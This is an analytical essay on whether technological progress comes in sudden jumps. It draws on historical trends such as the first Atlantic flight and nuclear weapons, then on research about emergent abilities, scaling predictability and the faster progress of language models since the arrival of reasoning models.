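Five more events were between ten and a hundred years ahead of a clear trend: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aeroplane, metal pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper. Another 48 appeared to be at least ten years ahead, but the earlier records were too sparse or erratic to make that remarkable.

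The large jumps had varied causes. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and its shells rose 25 miles into the air. The gun was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, so Grace suggests it may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was far faster than a ship for a short message, but slower for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

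If threshold accounts are right, many new abilities should also follow a jump, but that happened in only some of these cases. Within about a century of the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians had raised the height record from 62.5 to 146.5 metres, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The new ceramic superconductors, by contrast, started a period in which the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. By Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a jump is a warning of more fast progress, though Grace says someone should check the pattern before relying on it.

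Several famous inventions did not jump ahead of their trends. Book production doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it, but the jump when the press appeared was not much larger than others in nearby centuries. Penicillin did not make syphilis deaths fall abruptly below their trend, partly because an earlier drug already worked about as well, although it was terrible to take. Neither of the two AI trends jumped ahead by ten years. AlexNet, a neural network that did unusually well in a 2012 image-recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out.

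### Why the search gives no simple frequency

About a third of the trends (32%) contained a large, clear jump. AI Impacts treats this as an upper bound for similar technologies, because its researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The bound is rough because they studied only part of the history of some trends. Four of the ten largest jumps come from three measures of speed across the Atlantic, so the top ten would have been different if the researchers had chosen three measures of farming instead.

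The frequency of jumps also depends on whether it is measured per year or per record. On average, a trend had a large, clear jump in 0.1% of years, but 1.4% of new records were such jumps, and they accounted for 14% of all progress. If a field sets 50 records in ten years, its chance of at least one jump is about 1% using the yearly rate and about 51% using the rate per record. Neither rate is safe to use for AI, because the yearly rate includes long periods when little was happening, and the rate per record comes from fields that set records less often than AI does, which left more time for progress between records.

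Some measured jumps are due to quirks in the data. Columbus's second voyage was 1,465 years ahead of the trend in Atlantic crossings, mainly because his first voyage was slow and had not been aiming for the Americas. AI Impacts used its judgement to exclude this jump from its clear cases.

As the *Great Eastern* showed, the assumed trend can matter as much as the event. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent investigation, measures the ship by length instead of weight and gives another figure, about 40 years, because no ship was longer until 1899. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* counts 17 smaller jumps in the Royal Navy's largest ships between 1637 and 1876, but all of them disappear if the trend is assumed to be a hyperbola. Sempere found the same problem in records for travelling round the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead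 of trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the journey time. Halvings are the more sensible measure because the trend in hours saved soon predicts negative journey times, but the method doesn't require using them.

To reduce the selection problem, Sempere's later re-analysis, *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), considers 50 technologies chosen to be roughly a random sample. Between 4 and 12 of them, or 8 to 24%, had a big discontinuity at some point. Sempere puts the chance of a big discontinuity at about 1% a year for a technology that ever has one, five times the 0.2% that AI Impacts found for trends with at least one large, clear jump.

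The two results are hard to compare because they count different things. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020), a file of the judgements on each technology, places aviation's big discontinuity at the Wright brothers' first flights. AI Impacts doesn't count a technology's first step from zero, and places aviation's largest jump in 1919.

### The Atlantic flight

The 1919 flight is the clearest case of a gate, and it shows what determines the size of the jump. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were improving much more quickly, but could not yet fly far enough to compete.

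Aeroplanes did not start with a large advantage. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a substantial jump (Grace). By 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown could average 106 knots, or 122 miles an hour, in a modified bomber. The size of the jump follows directly:

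jump = aeroplane speed when the range became sufficient − ship speed

Aeroplanes had become about four times as fast in sixteen years, and the first transatlantic flight added all of that improvement to the Atlantic record at once. If aeroplanes had gained the necessary range halfway through that period, and their speed had been growing by a steady percentage, the first crossing would have been about twice as fast as a liner's. A threshold therefore produces a large jump only if the new technology becomes much better than the one in use before it passes the threshold.

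The speed of Atlantic crossings jumped by three and a half centuries of progress in 1919, when aeroplanes became able to make the journey, although aeroplanes themselves had not suddenly become faster. In a separate series of airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years of progress, in 1956. Crossing speed is the relevant measure for passengers, but only the steady progress in aeroplanes would have helped them predict the 1919 jump.

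Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can travel far only if it starts fast. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to make the shortest Atlantic crossing. Grace estimates that even this minimum speed would have been hundreds of years ahead of the trend in the late 1950s. Anyone who saw that rockets were gaining range could have predicted a large jump and estimated its minimum size.

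The Atlantic record also bears on whether effort makes progress smoother. Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, and their records improved in small steps. Setting records seems to have been less of a goal in the age of flight, when the steps were larger. AI Impacts takes this as weak support for the idea that jumps occur in measures that get less attention. But the 1919 flight came out of a race for a large prize from the *Daily Mail*. The shipping companies' efforts kept ships improving steadily but did not prevent a jump by aircraft.

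### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from about half as effective as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as effective. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress if the earlier trend was exponential, and more than 3,000 years under the other trends it tried.

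In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) explains the jump to nuclear weapons in two parts. The first is that nuclear reactions draw on a different physical force from chemical ones, and nuclear fuels typically store about 100,000 times as much energy by weight. Even the weakest nuclear source in Grace's comparison stores more than a thousand times as much as the best chemical fuel, with nothing in between. But a powerful new principle can bring only a small gain at first. The first jet-propelled cars to beat ordinary ones were only a little faster, although jets soon went much faster still. The second part of the explanation is therefore that a weak nuclear bomb was hardly possible. A chain reaction needs a critical mass, the minimum amount of material in which each splitting atom sets off at least one more, and little happens below that amount.

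A reader commenting on the essay disputes the second part. Impure plutonium can produce a weak explosion, and the United States later built a nuclear weapon with a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. In reply, someone noted that even this weapon seems to have been powerful for its weight, which is the relevant measure.

A rough calculation suggests that the jump would have been large even without the critical-mass threshold. If effectiveness quadrupled in a thousand years, it doubled every 500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, or 5,600 years. A bomb one hundredth as effective would have scored 45 and still been more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts likewise attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy rather than to the chain reaction. The critical mass therefore explains why the first bomb was not weaker, but most of the jump came from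 the new source of energy.

There was much less warning of this jump than of the Atlantic flight. The trend in chemical explosives gave no sign of it, and physicists mostly began to think nuclear weapons plausible only around 1939. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that nobody had considered investing in them and decided against it. Once governments took the possibility seriously, the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 prices within a few years. The jump over calendar time was therefore partly due to a sudden rise in spending, though no amount of money would have produced a chemical explosive 4,500 times as effective as TNT.

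Nuclear weapons may not have brought a jump in cost-effectiveness. An early bomb cost roughly $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 prices, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison is crude because it sets a complete nuclear weapon against only the explosive in an ordinary bomb. AI Impacts suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, such as cost, because people search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find.

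### Smooth trends made of uneven steps

In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson traced the cement, airline and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980. They found long periods of small improvements interrupted by occasional breakthroughs. Established firms tended to introduce the breakthroughs that built on existing skills, while new firms introduced those that made existing skills obsolete. Tushman and Anderson did not require a breakthrough to be worth ten years of progress, so their results show that uneven progress is common in industry, but not that jumps that large are common.

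Other researchers have used patents to look for breaks, since patents cite the earlier patents they build on. A patent that much of a field's later work builds on can mark a new direction in design. But a new direction doesn't necessarily bring a sudden gain in performance, so counting these patents is no substitute for counting jumps in performance.

Technological performance looks smoother when measured over longer periods. Studies of more than 30 kinds of technology found that each improved at a fairly constant percentage rate, though the rates differed greatly between technologies. In 2016, Doyne Farmer and François Lafond described long-run trends as wandering randomly around an exponential.

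Random variation can put a slowly improving technology ten years ahead of its trend without any breakthrough or threshold. Suppose a technology improves by 1% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. To get ten years ahead in a single year, it must improve by 11%, which is 10 points, or two standard deviations, above average. If the variation follows a bell curve, that happens about once in 44 years. A technology that improves by 40% a year with a standard deviation of 20 points, both measured in logarithms, would have to exceed its average by twenty standard deviations, which would essentially never happen by chance. AI Impacts' slow trends could therefore contain many accidental jumps, while a ten-year jump in a field that improves as fast as AI would need a special cause.

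A smooth long-run curve can also hide a succession of very different technologies. In the records for travelling round the world, aeroplanes replaced ships, and a spacecraft then replaced aeroplanes. Sempere points out that the rapid overall trend comes from these replacements, and that nobody could have predicted rockets from the improvement in ships. Extrapolating the overall curve would have worked better than extrapolating from ships alone, but it would not have shown which technology was coming next or what else it could do.

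### From the historical record to AI

As part of their case for smooth AI progress, Shah and colleagues use AI Impacts' search to support their argument that sudden advances average out or meet bottlenecks in a heavily funded field where the work divides into many parts. Researchers also try the easiest improvements first, which leaves fewer single ideas with large effects. Shah and colleagues argue that because many technologies have thresholds but large jumps are rare, crossing a threshold in AI should usually have little effect. They also cite language models, whose combined scores across many tasks mostly rise smoothly.

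The averaging works well if the parts improve independently. If a total is the sum of 100 equal parts, a sudden doubling of one part adds 1%. The averaging also works when the parts multiply, if jumps are measured in years of progress. If ten parts each double every ten years and the whole is their product, the whole doubles every year. A sudden doubling of one part is then ten years' progress for that part but only one year's for the whole. The averaging fails when one discovery improves many parts together. A better method of training a general model, for example, might improve nearly everything the model does. Shah and colleagues say only that they expect progress on different parts to be at least partly independent.

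Bottlenecks keep progress smooth only if the second-weakest part of a system is not much better than the weakest. Suppose a system is only as good as the weakest of its four abilities. If their levels are 2, 3, 4 and 5, raising the first to 5 improves the system from 2 to 3. If the levels are 2, 9, 9 and 9, raising the first to 9 improves the system from 2 to 9. The Atlantic flight was like the second case, because people had made aeroplanes faster for other reasons while their range was still too short. AI developers have a strong incentive to work on the weakest ability, which should keep the levels closer together if they can identify that ability and know how to improve it.

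AI Impacts considers a similar argument about AI. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough to go everywhere, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when the cars become common. AI Impacts replies that new technologies often replace old ones, yet large jumps seem rare, so this effect cannot often be large. It adds that people can use a partial system before it is complete, as drivers already do with computer navigation, but concedes that this has exceptions. A computer that reacts quickly but cannot drive safely does not help a human driver who reacts slowly. The same would apply to any AI ability that is useful only when the system works without a person.

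Shah and colleagues exempt a sufficiently large change of paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different way of building AI. Such a change could create new subproblems and a new rate of progress, and they would then have to rethink their safety plans. The exemption is large, because at least six of the ten largest jumps came from a new kind of technology: the two telegraphs, the aeroplane, the nuclear bomb, the missile and the ceramic superconductor. Shah and colleagues argue separately that the present paradigm will probably last, because it has most of the money and expertise and no mature rival. Shipping companies' investment in liners gave them a similar advantage over aeroplanes until 1919. Within the present paradigm, Shah and colleagues accept that a radically new training technique could be a jump over existing ones, but they consider it unlikely.

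Their use of the historical evidence also needs adjusting in both directions. They support their low base rate with an AI Impacts page that relies on "around five examples" from an unfinished investigation. The completed search found ten jumps of more than a century's worth of progress, and Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not that common.

However, many of those jumps were in features that people only partly cared about, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, including unclear ones. The six trends closest to a product's main purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, averaged 0.3 and had no large jumps. If each of these six had the same chance of a large jump as the whole sample (15 trends in 38), the chance that none of them had one would be about one in twenty. This favours the view of Shah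 and colleagues, which concerns general ability rather than a side feature. But the pattern is based on only six trends, and AI Impacts found it after sorting the data in several ways.

Sempere's 8 to 24% is the chance of a big discontinuity at some point in a technology's history, so the chance at a particular stage should be lower. If AI's history had ten stages and at most one such jump, equally likely to fall in any of them, a 24% chance overall would mean 2.4% for each stage, including the approach to human-level ability. But a jump may be more likely at some stages than others, especially if AI systems start to do much of the research themselves.

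Inferring that thresholds are harmless because jumps are rare is the weakest step, since it treats all thresholds alike. If the technologies in AI Impacts' search had crossed 1,000 thresholds and five crossings had led to large jumps, the average threshold would have had a 0.5% chance of causing one. If all five came from a group of 20 thresholds that had each held back a rapidly improving technology, the chance within that group would have been 25%. Nobody has made such a count. A forecaster who suspects a threshold in AI can learn more by measuring how far the technology's other parts have already advanced than by applying the average for all thresholds, though this would not reveal an undiscovered principle.

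## Abilities that appear as language models grow

Historical records show when a technology improved, but rarely what went into each improvement. Language models allow a more direct test for thresholds, because developers can train models of different sizes in much the same way and compare them. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Larger models usually take more computation to train.

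During training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The average error of these predictions, called the loss, falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that do not improve this way. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

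One example is arithmetic with numbers of two or three digits. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong, and scores rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA, the rise came at 68 billion. Another is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, which would score 25% on average, while some models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

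When a language model is too small to do a task, researchers can easily mistake its failure for a flaw in its design. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test at 540 billion parameters, without the design changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

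A sharp rise in a score does not always mean that a model has gained a new ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that anyone who claims a new ability is assuming that it is general, that it does not depend on memorised training data or other shortcuts, and that simpler models lack it.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

In chain-of-thought prompting, a user shows the model a few problems with the working written out, and the model writes out its own working before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. Given just eight worked examples, the largest PaLM model set a record on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, beating a version of GPT-3 that had extra training and a second program to check its answers.

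Prompting models to write out their working beat ordinary prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. When researchers instead trained models to do this, even one with 40 million parameters got better at adding eight-digit numbers. The tasks differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the size at which written working helps evidently depends on how a model learns to use it.

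Shah and colleagues note that this threshold is only the point where one method overtakes another, and that combined scores with chain-of-thought prompting improve smoothly as models grow. Both methods do equally well at that point, so the best available score starts to rise faster but does not jump.

That reasoning assumes that people already know the method when models reach the crossing point. But models large enough to benefit already existed when researchers described it, and they improved as soon as users changed their prompts. As with the Atlantic flight, the size of the gain depended on how far the technology had advanced before anyone could use it. Shah and colleagues warn that an outsider could find another such method that needs only ordinary access to a model. Many users would then suddenly have abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

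### How a chain of steps produces a sharp curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that emergent abilities result mainly from how researchers score the answers. An addition problem usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

chance of completing the task = pⁿ

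The table applies this to a task with five steps and to one with 32.

| Success rate per step | Average errors in five steps | Chance of completing five steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 33% | 0.08% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% | 72% |

The average number of errors falls in proportion to the failure rate per step, but the chance of a perfect result stays low for a long time and then climbs. A small test can hide the early progress. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem will score zero on a 20-problem test more than half the time.

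Multiple-choice tests create a sharp step in another way, because a model scores a point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. A model that gives the right option 22% and each of three wrong options 26% scores nothing, but it scores full marks if the right option rises to 28% and the others fall to 24%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when they scored whole answers to multiplication and addition problems, but the models improved smoothly with size when they counted wrong digits in the same answers. With more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance on whole answers. The researchers acknowledge that steps are not really independent, but accuracy still fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

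Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed to find there appeared under one of two scoring methods, exact match or multiple choice. On tasks where LaMDA had seemed to improve suddenly, the jump disappeared when they used a smoother measure. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable measure.

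### Whether partial credit is the right measure

Wei and colleagues had already found that small models were improving on six BIG-Bench tasks while their scores stayed near chance. They considered this at best an incomplete explanation of the sudden gains, partly because it didn't let anyone predict when the scores would rise. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Jason Wei defends the original reports by arguing that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Giving partial credit for each correct digit can also be misleading. If the answer is 378, both 376 and 978 have one wrong digit, but 376 is off by 2 and 978 is off by 600.

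Shah and colleagues largely accept the measurement explanation, but they acknowledge that people often care about the sharp measure because it reflects whether a system is useful. They also suspect that hindsight plays a role, since researchers tend to find the smooth measure after they have seen the jump. Some tasks, such as writing a program that has to work, have no obvious smooth measure.

The formula for chains therefore explains why usefulness can rise sharply even if nothing changes suddenly inside the model. It does not show that the rise is an illusion. Anyone who can identify the steps and measure success on each can use the formula to anticipate the rise.

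Even on tasks with many steps, models seldom go from failure to reliability in a single generation. Suppose a model has a 16% chance of error at each step of a 32-step task, and each new model halves that rate. The chance of finishing the task without an error rises from 0.4% to 7%, 27%, 52%, 72% and 85% over the next five models. A user would notice the change, but the rise from 7% to 85% would still take four new models. A much larger improvement between one model and the next could produce the whole rise at once.

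### Predicting emergent abilities

An ability that is emergent in the strict sense should be impossible to forecast from weaker models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to make such forecasts in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using about 100 public models. Many earlier studies had only a handful of models spread over a wide range of sizes, so a smooth but steep rise could look like a jump.

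Ruan and colleagues first reduced the models' scores on standard tests to a few underlying measures of ability. One general measure accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and within each family of models it rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to harder tasks. With a single measure, the curve is

log-odds of success = a + b × general ability

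where a and b are constants for each task. Every equal gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If that factor is ten and the odds start at 1 to 100, success rises from 1% to 9%, 50% and 91%. The curve is smooth, and the first two points are enough to predict the others, but a user would still see a nearly useless system become a reliable one within a few steps.

The method successfully predicted several supposedly emergent abilities using only models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a fairly small model. With models of the same strength, it also reliably forecast how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger ones. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over several steps. However, the method needs an existing test of an ability, so it cannot reveal an ability that nobody has thought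 to measure.

Shah and colleagues reviewed this and other evidence in 2025 and concluded that overall scores are fairly predictable. In one study, researchers predicted average performance across 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point from models trained with a twentieth of the computation. But in another, predictions for models trained with ten times the computation were off by up to 20 points. Scores on individual tasks were often unpredictable even when the overall score was predictable.

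Most reported jumps on individual tasks were no larger than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few jumps from chance to above 90%, including GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on a test that its designers had chosen because earlier models did badly on it. Both followed an increase of about ten times or more in training computation, a step that developers rarely take. This supports their view that complete surprises are uncommon, but a developer who skipped the intermediate sizes could be surprised by a rise that smaller steps would have made predictable.

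### A threshold in the loss

Model size is a poor guide to ability when training methods differ. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU because its developers trained it on more text and filtered that text better. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore compared models by their training loss. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

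On eight of twelve sets of tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then climbed gradually as it fell further. This is a change of slope, with no sudden jump in level. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−2.2), or 11%. This threshold applies only to this text and this way of dividing it into tokens.

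Du and colleagues also checked two of these four sets, MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, with smooth measures. The probability models gave to the right option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, the measure under which LaMDA's jumps had disappeared, began to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this does not always mean a model is getting better at the task. Suppose a model gives the right option 25%, one wrong option 70% and another 5%. If it spreads its probability evenly over all four options instead, its Brier score improves from 1.06 to 0.75 (lower is better), though the right option still gets 25%.

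These results are the best evidence here that some thresholds are more than an effect of scoring. Several abilities also began to improve at the same loss, as we would expect if their thresholds came from a shared prerequisite. But the four sets are less varied than they appear, since two are exams and the other two are the same maths problems in English and Chinese. It is also unclear what the prerequisite would be. It could be learning the multiple-choice format, but scores on a reading test in a similar format improved from the start, and the maths problems are not multiple choice.

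### Luck between training runs

Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they cannot tell how much of a jump is luck. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models. Those of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. The models had to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, they fell into two groups, those that had learned to do this and those that had not, with few in between. The groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of performance, so the scoring method alone did not create them.

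As the models grew, their chance of being in the successful group rose gradually. Suppose the chance is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. A laboratory that trains one model at each size may see failure, failure, success and success, and conclude that a model must reach the third size to have the ability. Another laboratory using the same method may see its first success at the first size or the fourth. The average over many models at each size would rise steadily.

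Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change. No model below a minimum size succeeded, while some above it succeeded almost perfectly. This minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded. On their account, a real threshold exists, but at a smaller size than a graph of single models suggests.

They found similar groups when they partly reset and retrained a 500-million-parameter language model 80 times and tested it on MMLU. This evidence is weaker, since many of the "successful" models had only learned to give a valid answer and did little better than guessing. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained from different random starts became more alike late in training, while smaller ones did not. If the pattern continues, luck may matter less for the largest models, but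 training them enough times to check would be too expensive.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models at the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In each successful run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose abruptly.

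The rise came when the model learned suitable attention patterns, the patterns that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. The repetition task required at least two, one for attending to the previous token and one for finding what to copy. When the researchers put the patterns from after the rise into a version of the model saved just before it, that version could do most of what the later one could. This is a concrete example of Yudkowsky's missing-piece argument, in which an ability appears once the last necessary part is in place, but it involves one narrow skill, while his argument is about general intelligence.

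Such a gain can be predictable when the parts of the mechanism behind it are known. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models and recorded when each learned to look back at the previous token. These times predicted almost exactly the order in which the models learned to continue repeated patterns, typically about 15% of the training run in advance. But in an artificial language where looking back was useful for another reason, the signal gave false alarms in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the later ability, while a signal that combined several parts of the mechanism gave none. Howe's preprint covers only small models and abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand, so it offers little help in predicting a gain in a large model when the last part is unknown.

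### A simulated attack with 32 steps

In current models, the same improvement in computer security skills can look gradual or sudden, depending on the measure. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

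The average share of the task completed rose moderately, from half to just over two-thirds of the steps, but the new model was the first to complete the whole attack. The formula for chains gives a rough idea of how small the underlying change might have been. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 would imply 97.6%. The chance of finishing would then be 22% for the older model and 46% for the newer one.

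Both models finished less often than that, perhaps because the late steps are harder. In a real attempt, a model can also retry a failed step. Still, the calculation suggests that halving the failure rate per step could account for much of the difference, without a new kind of ability.

Ten attempts per model are too few to measure the size of the change. If both models were equally likely to finish, all three successes in the 20 attempts would come from Mythos Preview about 11% of the time. The results also depend on how much computation AISI allows, since models were still making progress when they reached the limit. The simulated network had no active defenders, so finishing the test does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

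Later results make luck a less likely explanation. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts (Kumail Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). It also finished a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks that models can complete doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. In a follow-up in May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of its forecasts, but it could not yet tell whether they marked the start of a still faster trend.

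## Reasoning models and the faster trend since 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. Chain-of-thought prompting could already get ordinary models to show their working, but they relied on patterns learned from predicting text. Developers of reasoning models trained the working directly.

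They did this mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a maths problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. For coding problems, a computer checks whether the model's code passes a set of tests.

How well this training works depends on how good the model already is. If the model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, 64 attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If it succeeds once in 10,000, the chance is below 1%, and training has almost nothing to reinforce. Reinforcement learning may therefore add little until ordinary training has made a model good enough to succeed occasionally.

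Longer reasoning also takes more computation per answer, because the model does a similar amount of calculation for each token. The extra computation helps if the model uses it to find its own mistakes. For example, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 32-step task 19% of the time, but 44% of the time if it catches and corrects half of its mistakes.

### METR's time horizon

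METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, run a model on all the tasks, and fit a curve on which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer:

odds of success = (time horizon / task length)^β

A model succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can be trusted with an hour's work. The constant β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and a one-hour horizon, a model would complete 67% of half-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

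In January 2026, METR (2026) published estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks in research and software engineering. Horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, horizons grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year.

The recent figures are uncertain. Only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Its central estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. The new set raised the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and cut that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6. Revisions like these shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. In its progress report for February,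 METR (2026) considered even the enlarged set nearly saturated, meaning that too few tasks were hard enough to separate the best models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tests of language models stop being useful within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining more than 50 tests into one score per model. It gives each test a difficulty and a slope, and each model an ability:

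expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A statistical fit finds the values that best match all the known results. Models from 2023 and 2026 may have no test in common, but the fit can still compare them through models in between that were run on both older and newer tests.

Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index was new, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

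Developers can inflate models' scores by training them to do well on particular tests. Old scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch adds new results. More seriously, equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in ability only if the formula is right. If the scale were stretched differently, the same history could look straighter or more curved. METR fits a similar curve and also relies on programming tasks, so the two measures could share a distortion, and their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

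### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The study fitted eight curves to each measure over time.

| Curve | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
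| Linear | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | A separate a + bt for reasoning models and for others | Allows a jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break between them | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very slight steepening |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady steepening |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Steepening that depends on p |
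| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth by a constant percentage above a base |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Reaches infinity on a fixed date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch tested each curve on data it had not been fitted to. The researchers fitted the curves to the earliest models, measured their errors on later models, then added another observation and repeated the process. They decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only each company's main releases, and checked whether removing a few observations changed the ranking.

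The reasoning split did best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On any one measure, however, several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the study could not establish a precise rate. The comparison also relied partly on hindsight, since nobody fitting curves in early 2024 would have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models.

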